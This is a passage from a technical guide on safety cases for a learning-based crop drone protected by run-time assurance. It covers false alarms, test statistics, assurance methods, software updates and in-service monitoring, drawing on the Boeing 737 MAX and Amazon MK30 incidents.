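An unnecessary recovery can cause an accident. Suppose false alarms trigger one recovery every 1,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of these recoveries leads to an accident, perhaps because the drone turns into the path of another aircraft. False alarms would then cause one accident every million hours. That is ten times as many accidents as the independent failures in the calculation above would cause, even if every fence crossing led to an accident.

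The company therefore has to add this risk to the crossing rate before it adjusts the monitor. If a more sensitive threshold halved the protection's own failures but doubled the false alarms, it would prevent one accident every 20 million hours but cause one every million hours. Brat and Pai recommend weighing the harm from a failed response against the benefit of a successful one. They also suggest that a more safety-critical monitor may justify a higher false-alarm rate, but that is reasonable only if the recovery is fairly harmless.

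Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after automatic commands wrongly pushed their noses down. The commands came from MCAS, a function Boeing had added to improve handling at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the measured angle was too high in manual flight, MCAS moved the tailplane to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. In the first crash, a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, starting again each time the pilots had corrected it.

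Like MCAS, an RTA system can move the controls in response to a false reading. MCAS was not itself an RTA system, however. It added its own command to that of a trained pilot, whereas an RTA system selects between two complete sources of commands, one of which is an unproven function. F3269 also requires an input manager that checks data for consistency, and comparing the two sensors would have revealed a disagreement of 21 degrees.

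Boeing's testing of MCAS is a warning for anyone testing a recovery function. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted nose-down movement but not the sensor fault that could cause it. In the real flights, the faulty sensor triggered the movement, set off a stall warning and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter the movement within seconds, but they had to understand all of these problems at once, which made them less effective as a backup.

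The drone has a similar weakness. If a false position triggers the turn-back function, the function may use that same position to choose a direction and could turn the drone towards the real fence. Testers should therefore inject the false position and let the whole system respond, instead of commanding an unnecessary turn.

Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree too much. Disabling it is acceptable only because a pilot is there to fly the aircraft, and the same is true of the F-16's rule against starting a recovery after a subsystem failure.

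### How much testing can show

If the protection fails with probability p on each demand, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the value of p at which such a run of luck would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The company needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. If the test plan allows one failure, the company needs about 47,000 tests.

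Waiting for the network to misbehave 30,000 times would take 30 million flight hours, or 300 years for a fleet of 100 drones each flying 1,000 hours a year. For autonomous control in general, the *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) of the Have Leash flight test cites an estimate of hundreds of billions of hours. The company therefore has to create the demands itself, for example with a hostile program or, as Cofer describes, with a deliberately badly trained network.

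The drone's own target requires much less. It allows the protection to fail once in ten demands, so about 30 representative demands without a failure would be enough. The operator needs the stronger figure only to support a stronger claim, for instance to fly next to a crowded stadium.

It is difficult to show that simulated tests are representative. A simulator can run 30,000 demands overnight, but it reproduces only the faults that its developers thought of. Suppose that in one real demand in 100, a satellite signal reflects off a metal barn and hides the drone's true position, and the protection always fails when this happens. The real failure rate is then at least one in 100. A simulator that doesn't model these reflections won't show this failure even in 30 million runs. The company would need about 300 real demands to have a 95% chance of encountering the problem at least once. A reviewer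 should therefore ask how the company chose its test cases before asking how many it ran.

The uncertainties also add up. If the company has 95% confidence in the misbehaviour rate and 95% confidence in the protection's failure rate, it can guarantee only 90% confidence that both limits hold. To reach 95% overall, it could aim for 97.5% on each, which raises the number of error-free demands it needs from 30,000 to about 37,000.

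Test records have to show which function was flying. Hook and colleagues describe early flights in which a small drone's autopilot used deliberately unreliable position data, and the monitor handed control to a human pilot whenever the position jumped too far. The monitor intervened several times on every flight, and the handovers became so routine that it was sometimes unclear who was in control. Similarly, pilots testing the F-16's ground collision avoidance system believed they had flown a recovery, but the recordings showed that the system had started it slightly earlier. Without such recordings, a team could credit the monitor with a recovery that the pilot had flown, or the reverse.

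### AMLAS and SACE

A company can structure its safety case using two sets of guidance published by Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, each with templates for arguments in Goal Structuring Notation. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers a machine-learned component, and SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments) covers the complete system.

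| | AMLAS (2021) | SACE (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Safety requirements that the system places on the component | The environment and the tasks of the whole system |
| Stages | Six: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification, deployment | Eight: operating context, hazardous scenarios, safe operating concept, safety requirements, design, hazardous failures, operation outside the context, verification |
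| Use in the drone's case | Evidence for how often the network misbehaves | Evidence for the bounds, the coverage and the design of the protection |
| Main limitation | Assumes supervised learning before deployment | Needs other guidance for the details of a learned component |

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) explains that the AMLAS stages run alongside development and that developers use later results to revise earlier stages. The safety requirements for the model always concern its performance or its robustness. For the drone, a performance requirement might be that the network steers towards the fence no more than once in 1,000 hours. A robustness requirement might be that it stays within that limit even when the sun shines directly into the camera.

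SACE is the better starting point for a drone with RTA because most of the claims concern the aircraft and its surroundings. Its stage on operation outside the intended context is particularly useful because it requires the company to explain what the drone does when the wind exceeds the limit in flight. AMLAS then supplies the part of the argument about the network. If the company trained its autopilot by reinforcement learning, it would have to adapt the AMLAS stages on data and learning and justify the changes to the authority.

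Neither method sets a pass mark. A company can complete every template and still have a weak case, for example if its list of hazardous scenarios omits the footpath.

### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. If managers ask engineers to argue that a drone is safe, the engineers will collect reasons why it is. Leveson would have them look for ways it is unsafe.

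The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 is the best-known example of a poor safety case. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the danger. The people responsible for the actual safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for decades, and they treated the work as paperwork.

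The same bias can easily affect a safety case for RTA, because the company decides which demands are representative, which shared parts to list and what value of β to use. A small change in any of these can turn a failing case into a passing one.

Defenders of safety cases reply that other methods also rely on arguments but leave them unstated. Peterson and colleagues list a NASA project, Explicate '78, in which Michael Holloway reconstructed the argument behind DO-178C because the standard does not directly explain how meeting its objectives achieves its purpose. An engineer can follow such a standard without asking whether its assumptions fit the aircraft. Writing the argument down is worthwhile because it lets critics challenge it, but it does not make the people who write it any less biased.

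Independent review addresses the bias more directly. The reviewers should not have worked on the case, and their pay should not depend on the drone's approval. They also need access to the drone, the wiring diagrams and the raw test records, because the finished document will not include hazards that its authors overlooked. With that access, they can try to make the protection fail. A company could ask them to find one fault that disables both the network and the monitor, and count finding one as a success.

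Another remedy is to write the doubts into the case itself. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who call such doubts "defeaters", make them part of a method named Assurance 2.0. Each defeater stays attached to its claim until someone answers it with evidence or changes the claim. For the drone, the record for one claim might look like this:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | No single fault disables both the network and its protection. |
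| Defeater | Both use the same satellite receiver. |
| Response | The company gives the monitor its own receiver. |
| New defeater | A jammer near the field would block both receivers. |
| Response | The monitor selects a descent that needs no satellite signal when it loses its position. |
| Remaining doubt | A false signal could give both receivers the same wrong position, and the monitor would not notice. |

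The last entry shows the authority what it would be accepting. The authority could require a check against the drone's inertial sensors, limit flights to remote fields where a crossing would do little harm, or reject the claim.

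## Keeping the case valid after updates and in service

An authority accepts a safety case for one version of a drone, flown under stated conditions. The company will probably want to retrain the drone's network after the first season, but none of the 32 numbered requirements in F3269 covers upgrades, so the company has to work out for itself which evidence still applies. ASTM says the standard lets developers keep improving the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, but it says this only in the part that explains the standard's uses.

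### When the promise holds

Much of the evidence never depended on the network. The company tested the monitor with a hostile program in the network's place, and calculated the recovery turn from the drone's speed and bank angle. If a retrained network merely follows the crop rows more closely, these results remain valid. An upgrade that looks just as harmless can undermine them:

| What must stay the same | Upgrade that changes it | Consequence |
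|---|---|---|
| Bounds, and the assumptions behind them | The new network cruises at 33 m/s instead of 30. | With the wind behind it, the drone needs 212 metres to turn back instead of 185, and could cross the fence by 27 metres. |
| Timing | A larger network slows the shared processor and delays the monitor by 0.3 seconds. | The drone flies about 10 metres further before it turns. |
| Interfaces | The network commands a roll rate instead of a bank angle. | The company has to repeat its tests for jolts during a takeover. |
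| Independence | The network starts to use the monitor's satellite receiver. | One wrong position can mislead both. |

Whether the higher speed matters depends on how the company limited speed. If the monitor enforces a maximum of 30 metres per second, a faster network only makes the monitor take over more often. If the company relied on having observed that the old network never flew faster than that, the limit doesn't apply to the new network.

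### A worse network behind the same protection

All four conditions can hold while the drone becomes less safe, because the crossing rate in the safety case depends on how often the protection has to act. Suppose the retrained network steers towards the fence once in 100 hours instead of once in 1,000. The protection then acts ten times as often, so it fails ten times as often, although nobody has changed a proven part. If all failures are independent, the drone now crosses the fence once in a million hours instead of once in ten million. If 1% of misbehaviours have a cause that also disables the protection, the average time between crossings falls from 99,000 hours to 9,900, just short of the 10,000-hour target.

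A better network can still make the drone less safe. Suppose the new version misbehaves half as often as the original, but 5% of its misbehaviours start with a wrong position from the receiver it now shares with the monitor. The drone would cross the fence about once in 40,000 hours, compared with once in ten million hours with the old network and fully independent protection. A company that compared only the takeover rates would record this upgrade as an improvement.

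### The MK30 test crashes

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed at a test range in Oregon while the company was testing a software upgrade. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, the first drone cut power to its six propellers at 217 feet as it came in to land, and the second did the same at 183 feet four minutes later. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause was "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power in flight, according to *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the accident record.

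Rain's role in the incident is doubtful. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the update had made the drones' lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) more susceptible to rain, and that false readings made the software conclude that the drones had landed. However, FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

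Whether the lack of a backup contributed to the crashes is also in dispute. The previous model, the MK27, had two switches that closed on contact with the ground. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the MK27's software accepted a landing if two of its three sensors agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. It called the report misleading, rejected the suggestion that the old design would have prevented the crashes, and said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors.

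Extra sensors help only if the software combines them well. If three sensors each falsely detect a landing once in 1,000 flights, independently of each other, a drone that needs two of them to agree would wrongly cut its motors about three times in a million flights. An NTSB report describes another test aircraft whose software idled the lift motors if either its contact switches closed or it detected a spike in acceleration. Under a rule like that, adding a second sensor nearly doubles the chance of falsely detecting a landing.

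Neither the NTSB's probable cause nor these press reports mention run-time assurance or attribute the crashes to a learned component. The crashes still show why a company cannot treat every software update as an upgrade to the complex function. On a drone with RTA, height readings may also go to the monitor and the recovery function, so new sensor software calls for new tests of the input manager.

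An update installed across a fleet can give every drone the same fault, so if one fails without explanation, the operator should ground the rest.

### Checking an update before release

The company could use this procedure for a new version of its network:

1. List every difference from the approved version, including changes to sensor software, hardware and training data.
2. Run both versions through the same simulated flights, count the takeovers, and examine those that only the new version causes.
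3. Measure the monitor's longest delay on the real flight computer, with the new network under its heaviest load.
4. Trace the inputs of the network and the protection back to their sources, and look for any that they newly share.
5. Record the speeds, heights and bank angles at which the new version reaches the trigger threshold. If any are outside the range already tested, repeat the recovery tests and recalculate the coverage.
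6. Recalculate the crossing rate.
7. Install the new version on a few drones first, and keep the old one ready to restore.

The company can use the old version's service record to correct the simulated takeover rate. If the simulator predicted one takeover in 1,000 hours for the old version and the fleet had one in 400, a prediction of one in 800 for the new version suggests about one in 320 in service. This correction assumes that the simulator is equally wrong about both versions, which is risky if the new network was trained in the same simulator, because it may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

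A trial on a few drones can reveal a large deterioration but not a small one. If they fly 300 hours without a takeover, the company can say with 95% confidence that the takeover rate is below one in 100 hours, which rules out a tenfold increase. To show that the rate is still below one in 1,000 hours, they would have to fly 3,000 hours without one.

The company should agree with the authority, before the first approval, which changes it may make on its own. A reasonable division might be:

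| Result of the checks | Action |
|---|---|
| The four conditions hold, and the takeover rate is no higher than the safety case assumes. | Release the update, keep the evidence and notify the authority. |
| The takeover rate is higher, but the drone still meets its target. | Send the authority the revised calculation before the full release. |
| The update changes a proven part, a threshold, a shared sensor or the conditions of use. | Obtain approval before flying. |

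Amazon's next update also needed the FAA's approval. Daleo, a reporter at FLYING, wrote that the company had halted deliveries in Texas and Arizona to upgrade the software and would resume them once the FAA approved the upgrade. According to Claims Journal, the FAA approved the updates, including changes to altitude sensing, on 12 March 2025. Deliveries, which had stopped in January, resumed in April. A company that plans to retrain its network every month could not wait that long each time, so it has a strong reason to keep retraining separate from changes to sensors and proven parts.

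### What to record in service

Suppose the operator has 20 crop drones, each flying 500 hours a year, and the safety case assumes one misbehaviour per 1,000 flight hours. The operator should then expect about ten justified takeovers a year. The limits below are illustrative, and reaching any of them would reopen the safety case.

| Record | Example limit |
|---|---|
| Takeovers that the network made necessary | Four in a month, or 16 in 12 months |
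| Closest distance to the fence in each recovery | Any recovery that ends more than 5 metres closer than the model predicts for the recorded speed and wind |
| Near-threshold events, in which the drone comes within 20 metres of the threshold and turns back by itself | 80 in a month, if 50 is normal |
| False activations | Four in a month, if the case assumes one in 1,000 hours |
| Input drift, measured as the share of images whose brightness or blur is outside the range in the training data | 5% over a week, if the share was 1% at approval |
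| Flights outside the assumed conditions, such as in winds above 5 m/s | One |

The monthly takeover limit can detect a large increase in the takeover rate but would usually miss a doubling, which the 12-month limit is more likely to detect. If the rate has not changed, takeovers will reach the monthly limit of four by chance in about 1% of months. They will reach it in 97% of months if the rate has risen tenfold, but in only 9% if it has doubled. The 12-month limit has an 84% chance of detecting a doubling, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate has not changed.

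Near-threshold events can give an earlier warning because they are more common. A rise from 50 to 80 in a month is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the cause may be harmless, such as a farmer planting closer to the fence. The single-flight limit is strict because one flight outside the assumed conditions may indicate that the safeguards enforcing them have failed.

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems*, a 2026 conference paper from the University of the Witwatersrand, recommends monitoring a network's outputs as well as its inputs for drift. It distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the inputs look familiar but the right response has changed. A new crop with a different colour would cause data drift. If a strip of bare earth used to mark the edge of the field and now marks an irrigation pipe, that is concept drift, and checking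 the brightness and blur of the images would not detect it.

New surroundings can also affect ordinary sensors. After flying near Phoenix, Amazon found that desert dust could interfere with the MK30's altitude readings, and it gave this as the reason for its 2025 pause.

Operators can use service records to check how often the network misbehaves, but ten takeovers a year are far too few to confirm that the protection fails only once in 10,000 demands. The records would expose a problem with the protection only if it were very poor. The monitor's log also contains no entry for a danger that the monitor missed. If a false satellite position takes the drone over the fence, the log may show a normal flight. To find such cases, the operator needs an independent record, such as data from a separate tracker or a comparison of the drone's photographs with a map.

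### What EASA and ASTM ask for

EASA's proposed rules would make monitoring part of the approval. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency says organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. EASA also suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage performance degradation, data drift, cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. It advises authorities to request a description of this monitoring before discussing detailed approval routes, so applicants should plan their records before they apply.

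CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, expected that an AI-based traffic detection system could be approved in early 2026, with continuous safety assessment in service.

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* found that practical guidance for the operational phase remains vague or depends on processes led by developers and operators. Applicants therefore still have to propose most of the details and negotiate limits like those in the table above with the authority.

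ASTM is drafting a guide for faults that no single component causes, because existing standards do not address faults that span the drone, its supporting services, the operator and the environment. The *New Guide for In-Time Aviation Safety Management System (IASMS) Functionality* covers monitoring for such faults during flight, assessing their effect on risk, mitigating them, and exchanging the necessary data. ASTM lists the draft as in balloting. The guide is a reference for writing specifications, so a company could not show compliance with it as it can with F3269.

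Data exchange might help prevent accidents like two collisions in October 2025. FLYING reports that an MK30 on a delivery flight hit a crane in Tolleson, Arizona, and that a second MK30 hit the same crane while a construction worker was investigating the first impact. A crane can appear on a route after approval, creating a hazard even if every part of the drone works as specified. The second drone might have stayed clear if the route had closed automatically when the first stopped transmitting.

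### Components that keep learning in flight

When a company retrains its network on the ground, it can test the new fixed version before release. A network that learns in flight, such as the one in F3269's example of an adaptive flight controller, changes without that check. Its takeover rate can change from one flight to the next even though the monitor and the recovery function stay the same, so the promise of easy upgrades may not apply to it.

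Learning in flight also makes the service record weaker evidence. If 20 drones with the same frozen network fly 10,000 hours in total without a takeover, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the takeover rate is below about one in 3,300 hours. If each drone learns separately, each network has only 500 hours of evidence, and the bound for each rises to about one in 170 hours. That bound applies to the network's average rate over those 500 hours, and its weights have changed since then.

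EASA does not currently permit continuous learning during operation in certified environments. It expects systems to learn offline and updates to follow a controlled, documented change process. The FAA has not ruled out learning during operation, but its roadmap calls for extra oversight of systems that do it, including run-time monitoring and continued evaluation of their safety in service.

If an authority is willing to consider learning in flight, the company could design the protection to turn learning off and restore the last approved weights after one takeover. If learning had raised the misbehaviour rate to once in 10 hours, a drone would return to the approved network after one takeover, instead of needing about 50 over a year. If the safety case relied on the function that restores the weights, that function would need the same assurance as the other proven parts.

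A simpler option is to collect data during the day and retrain overnight. This counts as offline learning if the company tests each new version and documents the change before the next flight. If the drones install the new weights automatically without those checks, the company has the same problem as with learning in flight, except that it occurs once a day.
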